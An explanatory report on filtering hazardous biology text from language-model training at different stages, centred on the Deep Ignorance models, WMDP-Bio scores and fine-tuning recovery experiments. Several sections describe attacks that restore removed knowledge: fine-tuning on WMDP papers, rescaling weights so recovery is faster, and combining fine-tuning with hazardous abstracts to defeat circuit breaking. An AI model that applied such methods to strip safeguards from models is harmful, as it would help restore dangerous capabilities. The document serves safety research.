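# When hazardous data is excluded from training, and how long the exclusion lasts

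## Training stages and how lasting exclusion is measured

A large language model gets nearly all of its factual knowledge from its training text. Some of that text covers subjects the developer would rather keep out of the finished model, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, which is the usual example. The developer can exclude this text from all of training, exclude it from only one part, or train on everything and try to remove the knowledge at the end. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model, and train them further. With the right text, that training may restore the missing knowledge. The amount of further training needed to restore the knowledge is therefore a better measure of exclusion than whether the model lacks it at release.

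### The stages

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the longest. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large general corpus, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to slightly improve the predictions on that batch. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start and lower it over the rest of the run.

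Annealing, also called mid-training, is the short last stage of pretraining, in which developers give more weight to selected high-quality and specialist text. They lower the learning rate during this stage because large steps close to a good solution risk instability, while smaller steps suppress noise, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers commonly add the best data while the rate is falling fastest.

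*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a real training run in unusual detail. The 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, while the learning rate fell from a peak of 0.0003 to 0.00003. Annealing used another 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, and a further 50 billion were used to teach the model to handle long documents. At the start of annealing, the team raised the learning rate to about 0.0002, roughly seven times its value at the end of pretraining, so the first steps of this short stage were large. They then lowered the rate to zero.

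The final stage's share of training varies widely between models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main study of filtering for hazardous biology, annealed on 50 billion of its 550 billion tokens, or 9%. The small European model *MiniLingua* (2025) had a final stage of 10%, with high-quality text making up 30% of the mixture. An experiment in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 500 billion tokens for the final stage after 2 trillion, or 20% of the total. Filtering only the last stage can therefore mean filtering anywhere from a fiftieth to a fifth of the training text.

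Pretraining produces a base model. Continued pretraining means training that model further on a new corpus with the same next-token task. It has no standard length. The earlier run usually ended with a learning rate at or near zero, so the developer has to raise it again for the new text to have much effect.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, it consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. This took about 9 of the 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter version. Post-training has no single standard learning rate either; the team tried four for the supervised step alone.

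### Filtering, unlearning and the four schedules

Filtering removes documents or tokens on a hazardous subject before the model trains on them. O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms. Their stricter filter discarded every flagged document, while their milder one used a small classifier to decide which to discard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, also describes filtering single tokens, which harms wanted abilities less than dropping whole documents does. Every filter misses some hazardous material, so exclusion is never complete in practice.

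Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the hazardous knowledge. In one well-known method, circuit breaking, the developer trains small additions to the weights. These push the model's internal activity on hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. Barez and colleagues warn that such methods may suppress the behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. In support of this concern, O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undid existing techniques within a few hundred steps.

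Combining these tools with the stages gives four schedules.

| Schedule | Hazardous text in pretraining | Hazardous text in annealing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude throughout | No | No | Nothing further |
| Expose early, exclude late | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Exclude early, expose late | No | Yes | Nothing further |
| Expose throughout, remove afterwards | Yes | Yes | Unlearning |

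Anyone who already holds a base model trained on unfiltered data can no longer exclude hazardous text from every stage of training. They can still filter it from the remaining stages or try to remove what the model has learned. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the main pretraining run took about 44 days and annealing about a day and a half, so a developer who could get lasting exclusion by filtering only the last stage would avoid nearly all the training time needed to start again. No published experiment appears to cleanly compare filtering throughout with filtering only the last stage for hazardous knowledge. The evidence comes from related cases, each relevant to part of the question.

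### What WMDP-Bio measures

Measuring how long exclusion lasts requires a test of the excluded knowledge. The standard test for biology is WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of bioterrorism. The questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A high score shows that a model has learned the surrounding science, but not that it could help someone through the laboratory work.

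Some of the test's questions can also be answered correctly without knowing the subject, which matters for comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the question. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models got right this way and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also made a second version, of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The model scores how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the most likely one counts as its choice.

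The two versions can rank models differently. One of the team's filtered models scored 35.4% on the robust set and 24.4% on the second version, while another scored 34.0% and 26.8%. With so few questions, gaps this small may well be chance, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one model knows less than another.

### Recovery cost

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) formally defines recovery cost as a hitting time. The definition applies to a fixed attack, specified by which weights the attacker may change, the update rule, the step sizes and the data. If L(t) is the model's expected error on the attack data after t steps, the recovery cost is the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold chosen beforehand. If the error never falls that far, the recovery cost is infinite.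 When an attacker can choose among several attacks, the recovery cost is the minimum over all of them, because the attacker will choose the quickest.

The measured effort to recover excluded knowledge is an upper limit on the effort required, since a better attack may need less. For example, Rosati and colleagues show that rescaling a model's weights without changing its outputs can alter the speed of recovery enough to eliminate the measured gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model.

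The threshold matters as much as the attack. In a hypothetical example, models A and B take a test on which an unfiltered model scores 45%.

| Fine-tuning steps | A: test accuracy | A: held-out loss | B: test accuracy | B: held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 2.60 | 30% | 2.90 |
| 100 | 33% | 2.40 | 36% | 2.70 |
| 300 | 36% | 2.15 | 41% | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 1.95 | 43% | 2.20 |
| 3,000 | 46% | 1.80 | 44% | 1.98 |

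Held-out loss is the error in predicting hazardous text that the attacker did not train on, so a lower loss means more knowledge. If the threshold is 40% accuracy, B reaches it at 300 steps and A at 1,000, so A looks about three times as durable. If the threshold is a loss of 2.0, A reaches it at 1,000 steps and B at 3,000, so B looks more durable. If the attacker has to match the unfiltered model's 45% accuracy, A does so at 3,000 steps and B never does. The models are the same in each comparison, but B learns to choose among four options long before it can predict the text well. The accuracy to match can also change, because an attacker can fine-tune the unfiltered model too.

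Real measurements show the same sensitivity. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model needed a median of 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training examples, and the filtered model needed 150. At the end of the attack, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on held-out examples and the filtered model scored 45.3%. The filtered model had fitted its training examples almost as quickly but generalised from them much less.

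A count of training steps means little without the batch size, so token counts are easier to compare between studies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Each step held at most about 33,000 tokens, compared with 4.2 million in a step of their pretraining, so the whole attack covered no more text than about 78 pretraining steps.

### The never-exposed control

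A capable model learns new material quickly whatever its history, so fast recovery of hazardous knowledge doesn't necessarily show a trace of early exposure. Suppose a model was trained on hazardous text early in pretraining, the developer filtered everything afterwards, and the model now recovers the knowledge in 300 steps. That speed may come from the model's existing grasp of scientific English and ordinary cell biology rather than from the early exposure. Rosati and colleagues point out that safe data can support a harmful task without containing any of the harmful examples.

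A never-exposed control shows how much the earlier exposure left behind. This is a second model trained in the same way on the same amount of text, but without the data in question from the start. If the control needs 900 steps to learn the excluded material and the exposed model needs 300, early exposure saved 600 steps. Psychologists call such a reduction in relearning time "savings". If both models need 300, the exposure left nothing that the attack could detect. An unfiltered model can't replace the control, because comparing against it shows only how much knowledge the exclusion removed.

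Barez and colleagues describe the forked run, a design that suits such questions. The researcher starts two or more continuations from one saved state of a model and changes a single factor between them. A fork late in training takes little compute. But studying exposure at the beginning of pretraining requires a fork at the beginning, and the control then takes as much compute as the model itself. One run of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 hours of processor time on high-end chips. This compute requirement probably explains why such controls are rare at realistic model sizes.

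### Two expectations

There are respectable reasons to expect that later training overwrites early exposure, and also to expect that it does not.

A toy model by Rosati and colleagues illustrates the case for overwriting. It has a single weight, which starts at zero. One harmful example pulls the weight towards +1 or −1, and every safe example pulls it back towards zero. With a step size of η, the harmful example moves the weight by η, and each later safe step multiplies what is left by (1 − η). If η is 0.1 and the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.1 in the harmful direction. If fifty safe steps follow the harmful example, about 0.0005 remains. Suppose an attacker then fine-tunes each model on the harmful example, also with a step size of 0.1, until the error falls to 0.01. This takes 18 steps for the model trained on the harmful example last and 19 for the model trained on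 it before the safe steps. A model never trained on the example also takes 19. The sign of the remaining weight still shows which way the harmful example pulled, but this doesn't reduce the number of steps the attacker needs.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, inserting a fixed amount of training on a target task at different points in a stream of other text. Recovery tended to be faster when the target data came later in the stream. This is consistent with later training overwriting what the model learned earlier, but the trend alone doesn't show whether the earliest exposure had any lasting effect.

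The opposite expectation is based on how networks develop. Barez and colleagues cite work on critical learning periods, in which poor data caused permanent deficits early in training but not later. They also report that a model's internal features form, then drift, and eventually settle. Early text that helps shape those features could have an effect that later text builds on and never removes. However, these findings are weak evidence for that, because a lasting deficit from degraded data is different from a lasting memory of a particular subject, and a shared feature may serve harmless biology just as well.

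The learning rate complicates both expectations. Early data gets large updates, but more training follows that can weaken them. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this trade-off by further training models that had finished a first run on web text, varying when mathematical text appeared but keeping the total number of mathematical tokens fixed. When the learning rate fell throughout, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave better final results on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end worked better. The study measured performance at the end of training and did not test recovery after an attack. Still, the schedule may also reverse the effect of order on what a model retains, so a finding about early and late exposure may hold only under the learning-rate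 schedule used.

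## Exclusion from start to finish: the Deep Ignorance models

The Deep Ignorance models provide the fullest evidence on excluding hazardous text from every stage of training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues released the study in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Their filters kept most of the hazardous text out of both pretraining and annealing. A developer who filters only one stage is unlikely to do better, so these models are the benchmark for judging less thorough schedules.

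### The training text and the filters

The pretraining text was about 410 million documents from DCLM, a corpus of English web pages. Half of the annealing text was more web pages from the same corpus. The other half came from more carefully chosen sources, with scientific papers supplying 23% of the annealing tokens, instructions and questions with answers 20%, and Wikipedia 7%. The learning rate rose again at the start of annealing and then fell to zero. The team used more scientific text than the developers of Olmo 2, an earlier open model. It wanted an unfiltered model that scored well on WMDP-Bio, so that there would be enough biology knowledge for filtering to remove.

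The unfiltered model is weak for its size. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their budget for filtered versions. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, compared with 58% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Both filters use a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The team built it from 15,231 papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as close to hazardous biology. A large language model extracted the technical terms from each paper, then judged whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the labelled papers rather than in papers on general biology.

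The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in labelled test sets, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, depending on the test set. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and the name of a common liquid for growing cells, so it's not surprising that it also removes a lot of ordinary biology.

The classifier in the milder filter can keep some of that ordinary biology in the training data. It is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to identify hazardous text. It reads long documents in pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold. The team set the threshold very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a flagged document is kept only if every piece scores close to zero. The version of the two-step filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation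 of a training run.

The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Adding the classifier as a second step reduced removals from the annealing data to 4.96%. The team trained the filtered models on slightly more than one full pass of their remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. They filled the gaps in the annealing data with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

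These shares work out to roughly 34.5 million flagged documents in pretraining and 8.3 million in annealing. A developer who filtered only one stage would still train on millions of flagged documents in the other, though about half of them may be harmless.

### Filter strictness at each stage

The team trained four filtered models, one for each way of choosing between the strict filter (blocklist alone) and the milder filter (blocklist, then classifier) in each of the two stages. The proxy knowledge columns show scores on the two versions of WMDP-Bio described earlier. Random guessing scores about 25% on both. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

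| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple choice | Options not shown together | Average of the two | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Strict | Milder | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Milder | Milder | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Milder | Strict | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

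Filtering worked at release. All four filtered models score about 9 points below the unfiltered model on average, and they are close to random guessing on the version without visible options. Filtering hardly changes general performance. On multiple choice, the filtered models still score 9 to 12 points above chance. This could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at eliminating implausible options, but the near-chance results without visible options make the second explanation more likely.

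A filter might also lower scores by removing exam-style biology documents, which contain blocked terms but give the model practice with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning two of the models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents on other subjects. The unfiltered model gained 2.07 points on the robust questions and the filtered model gained 1.96. Because the gains were similar, the gap between the models' scores probably reflects knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the format.

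The four filtered models' averages span 1.07 points, a difference that could be due to chance. With 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and with 1,076 questions, a score near 25% has one of about 1.3. The team trained one model per combination, so the table doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs with the same filters. Scores also vary slightly when the same model is tested again. In different tables of the paper, the unfiltered model scores 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% on the robust questions.

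Averaging the models in pairs does little to show whether filtering matters more in pretraining or annealing. The two with the strict filter in pretraining average 30.1%, and the two with the milder one average 30.7%, but this 0.6-point difference is well within chance. If we pair the models by annealing filter instead, both pairs average 30.4%.

A more basic problem is that this grid can't show which stage to filter, because every filtered model had a filter in both. The milder filter still kept the hazardous text out of annealing. The additional documents it let through contained blocked terms, but a cautious classifier had judged them harmless. The grid is useful for designing a filter, because it tests whether a developer can safely keep that borderline text. That seems safe, since keeping it raised general scores slightly in most comparisons and had no clear effect on proxy knowledge.

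Answering that would take two more models, one with hazardous text only in pretraining and one with it only in annealing. The study has neither, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists saved states from both stages that other researchers can build on. The team also released a model with a much weaker filter, which removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, but the grid leaves it out. That model's scores would have helped show how much hazardous text a filter can miss before the knowledge returns.

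One experiment changed only the annealing text. The team had a language model rewrite the papers on hazardous biology with false information, then added the rewritten papers to the annealing data for models trained with the strict filter throughout. The team hoped that false beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. Under attack, the models learned slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice questions, but on most other measures they did no better than models with filtering alone, and their proxy scores often went up. Because the added information was false, newly learned facts can't easily explain that rise. The team suspects that text resembling biology papers made the models better at guessing on the test, which is a reason to interpret any small rise in WMDP-Bio scores after fine-tuning with caution.

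### What 10,000 steps of fine-tuning recovered

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. These include the papers behind the test's questions, so the text was about as relevant as an attacker's could be. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The team did four runs on each model, two updating all the weights and two updating only small additions to them, and averaged the results. Earlier studies that tried to recover this kind of biology knowledge by fine-tuning had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer.

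O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below the unfiltered baseline's after the attack. The filtered models met this standard for all 10,000 steps, but they still learned from the papers. Scores rose for every model, and the team says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of high-quality text.

This attack would need more than 10,000 steps to bring the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's score. How many more is unknown, because the attack ended there. The second half of the attack repeated the papers from the first half, so an attacker with twice as many papers might have got further in the same number of steps. The result therefore depends partly on the size of one dataset.

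The two main filtered models also had only a small gap to close. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they started just 8 or 9 points below the unfiltered model, and practice with the question format alone gave about 2 points. A stronger unfiltered model would widen this gap and make the measurement more precise. But the same extra training that strengthened it would also give its filtered counterpart a better grasp of ordinary biology, which might help that model learn the excluded material faster. The study can't show which effect would be larger, because all its models are the same size and had the same amount of training.

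The filtered models improved when the team trained them on the papers, but they remained behind the unfiltered baseline. This is a good result, though public statements have sometimes overstated it. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The filtered models did have a basis for learning, since they had the same general ability as the unfiltered one and improved with training.

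O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost little. They expect attackers to be limited by data instead. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly hazardous text would presumably be harder to collect than the harmless text they used as a stand-in.

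*Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training text, provides some later evidence on how much data an attacker needs. The researchers fine-tuned the strictly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the same WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the robust questions. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates and trained again, the error on the test questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

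A small part of the text accounts for much of the effect, so an attacker with a smaller set of the right passages might do nearly as well as one with a large collection. But the researchers found those passages by starting with the whole collection and a test to score it against. An attacker without either would have to know in advance which passages matter, and someone who knows that may not need much help from the model. The data shortage is a plausible obstacle, but nobody has yet reliably measured how much it would hinder an attacker.

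A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed almost as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of the weights but preserves the general ability to read and apply a scientific text, which fine-tuning also relies on.

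The durability seems specific to knowledge. Pratyush Maini and colleagues had earlier trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and found the filtered model only slightly more resistant. They suggest that filtering works when a behaviour requires precise facts found in a small set of documents, but is much less effective against general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can learn from almost any text. The evidence for this contrast is suggestive at best because the models were small.

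### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The study compared filtering with two ways of removing the knowledge afterwards, both applied to the unfiltered model. The first, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer searches for small changes to the model's internal activity that would bring the unwanted answers back, and trains the model to withstand them.

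At release, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, though filtering had a slight advantage when the options weren't shown together. Circuit breaking also did better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, while filtering did better on average against prompts containing automatically optimised strings of text. A developer who tested only the released models might well have picked circuit breaking, because it needs no new pretraining run.

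Under fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models returned to baseline scores after a small part of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as many steps. This contrast is the strongest evidence in the study, because both sets of models started with equally low scores. The circuit-broken models had trained on the hazardous text, and that knowledge appears to have survived circuit-breaking.

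Repeating the fine-tuning with harmless Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers supports the same reading. The filtered models' proxy scores didn't improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles contained nothing to teach the model about hazardous biology. The knowledge that returned must therefore have been in the weights already. This also means people with no bad intentions could undo circuit breaking just by adapting the model to their own documents.

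Filtering and circuit breaking can work together. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to example questions in the prompt and to direct manipulation of its internal activity. It also made the model worse at using hazardous abstracts in the prompt, which filtering alone couldn't do. But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract, because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the missing facts.

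### Does the resistance depend on how the weights are written?

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues used the rescaling effect mentioned earlier to challenge the fine-tuning result. They argue that the filtered models' resistance is an artefact of their particular set of weights. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, but the same fine-tuning can change them at different speeds.

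An example with one weight shows how storing the same model differently can speed up fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has to move a weight w from 0 to 1, the error is ½(w − 1)², and the step size is 0.01. Each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so covering 90% of the way takes 230 steps. Now suppose the weight is stored as w = 3v and the training program adjusts v with the same step size. The model's outputs are the same as before. The slope of the error with respect to v is 3(w − 1), and any change in v moves w three times as far, so each step removes 9% of the remaining distance and covering 90% of the way takes only 25 steps.

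If a model had only one weight, an attacker could get the same result by choosing a larger step size. In a large model, rewriting the weights can speed up change in some directions and slow it in others, which can't be reproduced with a single step size.

The researchers also prove that a model's lack of information about the excluded text does not guarantee any minimum recovery time. Their simplest case is a model that predicts y as a·x, where x is either +1 or −1 and the correct answer is y = x. At release a is 0, so the model's output reveals nothing about the answer, and it has never trained on an example. The error on any example is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to exactly 1, which makes the model always right. A filtered language model could similarly know nothing about the excluded text and still learn it quickly, if its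 general scientific training has prepared it well enough.

To test the point on real models, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model into a form that learns slowly, and those of the model with the strict filter throughout into a form that learns quickly. They checked that the outputs stayed the same. The table shows the results after 293 steps of fine-tuning, with the spread over three runs that differed only in the order of the training examples.

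| Model | Weights | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median steps to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Slow form | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered | Fast form | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

The filtered model in its fast form matched the unfiltered model's training accuracy and speed, while the unfiltered model in its slow form took longer than the filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. Elsewhere in the paper they limit this conclusion to these runs and this budget, which makes it much easier to defend.

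Training lasted only 293 steps on 1,172 short questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used 10,000 steps on long passages from scientific papers. The experiment was too short to show whether a change of form that speeds up the first few hundred steps would close the gap permanently or only bring earlier progress that still levels off below the baseline.

Rosati and colleagues also used a different kind of attack, training the models on WMDP-Bio questions and testing them on 100 others. Their questions came from the full test, including those that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered model as released ended at 45.3% on the held-out questions, which is about what always choosing the longest option scores on the full test. Some of its gain could therefore be skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers and tested on questions, which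 is closer to what an attacker would do to teach the model the subject.

Held-out accuracy is the better guide to recovered knowledge. On that measure, the filtered model in fast form reached 54.0%, up from 45.3% but still 6 points behind the unfiltered model as released. With only 100 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so both the improvement and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

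The comparison is also uneven. The researchers gave the filtered model its fast form and the unfiltered model its original or slow form, and didn't report the unfiltered model in a fast form. An attacker can rewrite either model, and the difficulty of recovery depends on the easiest available attack, so the fastest form of each model should be compared. If rewriting also speeds up recovery in the unfiltered model, some of the advantage of filtering would reappear. Slowing the unfiltered model down doesn't make it durable, because an attacker who knows about the change can reverse it. The slow form does show that a developer could easily produce an impressive step count without excluding any data.

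It's also unclear how far the effect carries over to other training methods. The researchers used plain gradient descent, for which their mathematics is exact, and say other methods need separate analysis. Most fine-tuning of language models uses methods that adjust the step size for each weight separately, which could weaken or otherwise change the effect of rewriting.

Even with these weaknesses, the objection supports the warning by O'Brien and colleagues that better attacks than theirs probably exist. It also means that models from separate training runs may by chance end up with weights in forms that train faster or slower, so a difference of 25 steps in 150 is poor evidence that one training schedule excludes knowledge more durably than another.

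The contrast with circuit breaking is better supported. Rosati and colleagues did not test the circuit-broken Deep Ignorance models, and the form of the weights can't explain how training on Wikipedia restored knowledge of hazardous biology. The main doubt is about how much longer a filtered model takes than an unfiltered one to reach the same level of knowledge in the subject. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Settling this would require putting both models into the fastest-learning form an attacker can find and training both on the papers for the full 10,000 steps or more, which no one seems to have done yet.

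## Exclusion only in the final stage of pretraining

Every filtered Deep Ignorance model trained on filtered text from the start of pretraining. A developer whose model has finished pretraining on unfiltered text would have to start again to do the same. If the model has not yet been through annealing, filtering only the annealing data would take much less computation. EleutherAI published the unfiltered model as it stood after 500 billion tokens, just before annealing, so anyone with enough computing power could finish it on 50 billion filtered tokens. Nobody appears to have done so, or to have filtered hazardous text from annealing alone in any other model, but the published scores and settings give a fair idea of what would happen.

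### How much exposure a late filter prevents

The blocklist flags 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. If flagged documents are about as long as the others, the model reads roughly 42 billion flagged tokens in pretraining, and a filter applied only during annealing keeps out another 4.7 billion, a tenth of the total. Before the filter starts, the model has already read about 138 times as many flagged tokens as there were tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' entire fine-tuning attack. Much of the flagged text is harmless, but if 44% of it is hazardous, the lowest figure from the blocklist's tests, the ratio is still about 60.

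The assumption about length is weak. Web pages average about 1,220 tokens in both stages, but scientific documents in the annealing data average 368 tokens, and the main set of instruction examples averages 294. If all 8.3 million flagged annealing documents were as short as the average scientific one, a late filter would keep out about 3.1 billion tokens, or 7% of the flagged text. If they were all as long as the average web page, it would keep out about 10.2 billion, or 19%. The blocklist flags a document only if it contains two matching terms, which is more likely in a long document, so the true token counts are probably higher in both stages.

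The weakest filter in the release suggests a figure near the top of that range. It removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, which made up 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. The most clearly hazardous text was therefore about twice as common in annealing. If documents in both stages were the same length on average, annealing contained about 18% of this text.

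This small part of the data seems to matter a great deal. EleutherAI reports that the model trained with the weakest filter scored 38.0% on the robust multiple-choice questions and 29.4% on the version without visible options. On both tests, removing 1% or 2% of the documents lowered the score by about 65% as much as the stricter filters did on average. A developer who filtered only the annealing data would leave nearly 4 million of these documents in the pretraining data.

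The share of exposure that a late filter prevents also depends on how long the last stage is. Annealing accounted for under 2% of the training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so filtering only that stage would prevent far less exposure, unless the annealing data had an unusually high concentration of hazardous text.

### Why the last tenth may count for more

A token count weights all text equally, but a model probably learns more per token from annealing text, because developers choose that text for quality. O'Brien and colleagues also chose theirs with WMDP-Bio in mind. Besides the scientific papers, their mixture included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a large collection of instructions and questions in many formats, including multiple choice.

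The learning rate also matters. The team lists a peak of 0.0003, and pretraining ended at 0.000012. If annealing started from the same peak, its learning rate averaged about 0.00015, compared with about 0.000014 over the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. Text in annealing therefore got updates about ten times as large as the same amount of text just before it. Annealing had no such advantage over pretraining as a whole, because it accounts for about 9% of the learning rate summed over every step, the same as its share of the tokens.

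Recency could also help, because nothing comes afterwards to overwrite what the model has just learned. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its training text, offers some support. It compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and counted how many of the facts in the text between them the model had learned and how many it had forgotten. Both happened throughout training, but the model learned the highest percentage in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. A low rate evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning facts. However, the result may be due as much to the model having become a better learner as to recency, and the learning rate in that run fell steadily instead of rising again for a final stage.

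### What the model knew before annealing

EleutherAI's scores for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones just before annealing provide a more direct check. The table compares these scores with those of the finished models.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple choice, before → after annealing | Options not shown together, before → after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.25% → 42.97% | 36.06% → 36.34% |
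| Strict | Strict | 33.29% → 35.37% | 25.65% → 24.44% |
| Strict | Milder | 33.29% → 33.99% | 25.65% → 26.77% |
| Milder | Milder | 33.53% → 35.25% | 24.72% → 25.74% |
| Milder | Strict | 33.53% → 36.75% | 24.72% → 25.19% |

On the version without visible options, annealing barely changed the unfiltered model's score, even though its annealing data included hazardous text and plenty of science. The model already led the filtered models by 10 or 11 points before annealing. Averaged over the two tests, its lead was 7.9 points before annealing and 9.2 points afterwards, so about 85% of the final gap existed before annealing.

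An effect of the hazardous annealing text is harder to rule out on the multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model gained 4.7 points on them, while the filtered models gained 1.9 on average. The filtered models can't have learned much hazardous biology from filtered text, so their gain probably comes from practice with the question format. The hazardous text might explain the remaining 2.8 points of the unfiltered model's gain. But practice with the format may also help a model more when it knows more of the answers, and with only one run per model, the difference could partly be chance, so the hazardous text may have added nothing the tests can detect.

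If filtered annealing changed the unfiltered model's scores by as much as it changed the filtered models' scores, a model filtered only in annealing would score about 40% on the multiple-choice questions and 36% without visible options. By this rough estimate, its average would be 38.3%, compared with 39.7% for the fully unfiltered model and 30.4% for the filtered ones. Late filtering would achieve only about 15% of the reduction from filtering throughout, so an attacker would have almost no lost knowledge to recover.

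This forecast assumes that the unfiltered model forgets nothing during annealing. The model's steady score on questions without visible answer options can't confirm this, because its training data included hazardous text until the end. Filtering late can only work if a model loses hazardous knowledge after it stops training on such text.

### Does the knowledge fade?

A model can lose some of what it learned even without competing material. Training programs commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the data keeps it large. O'Brien and colleagues set the decay to 0.1. In its usual form, this shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to a tenth of the learning rate. A weight that the data doesn't renew would shrink by about 16% over annealing, compared with about 84% over the whole of pretraining. Annealing is too short for weight decay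 to remove much, so a large loss would have to come from new learning that disrupts the old.

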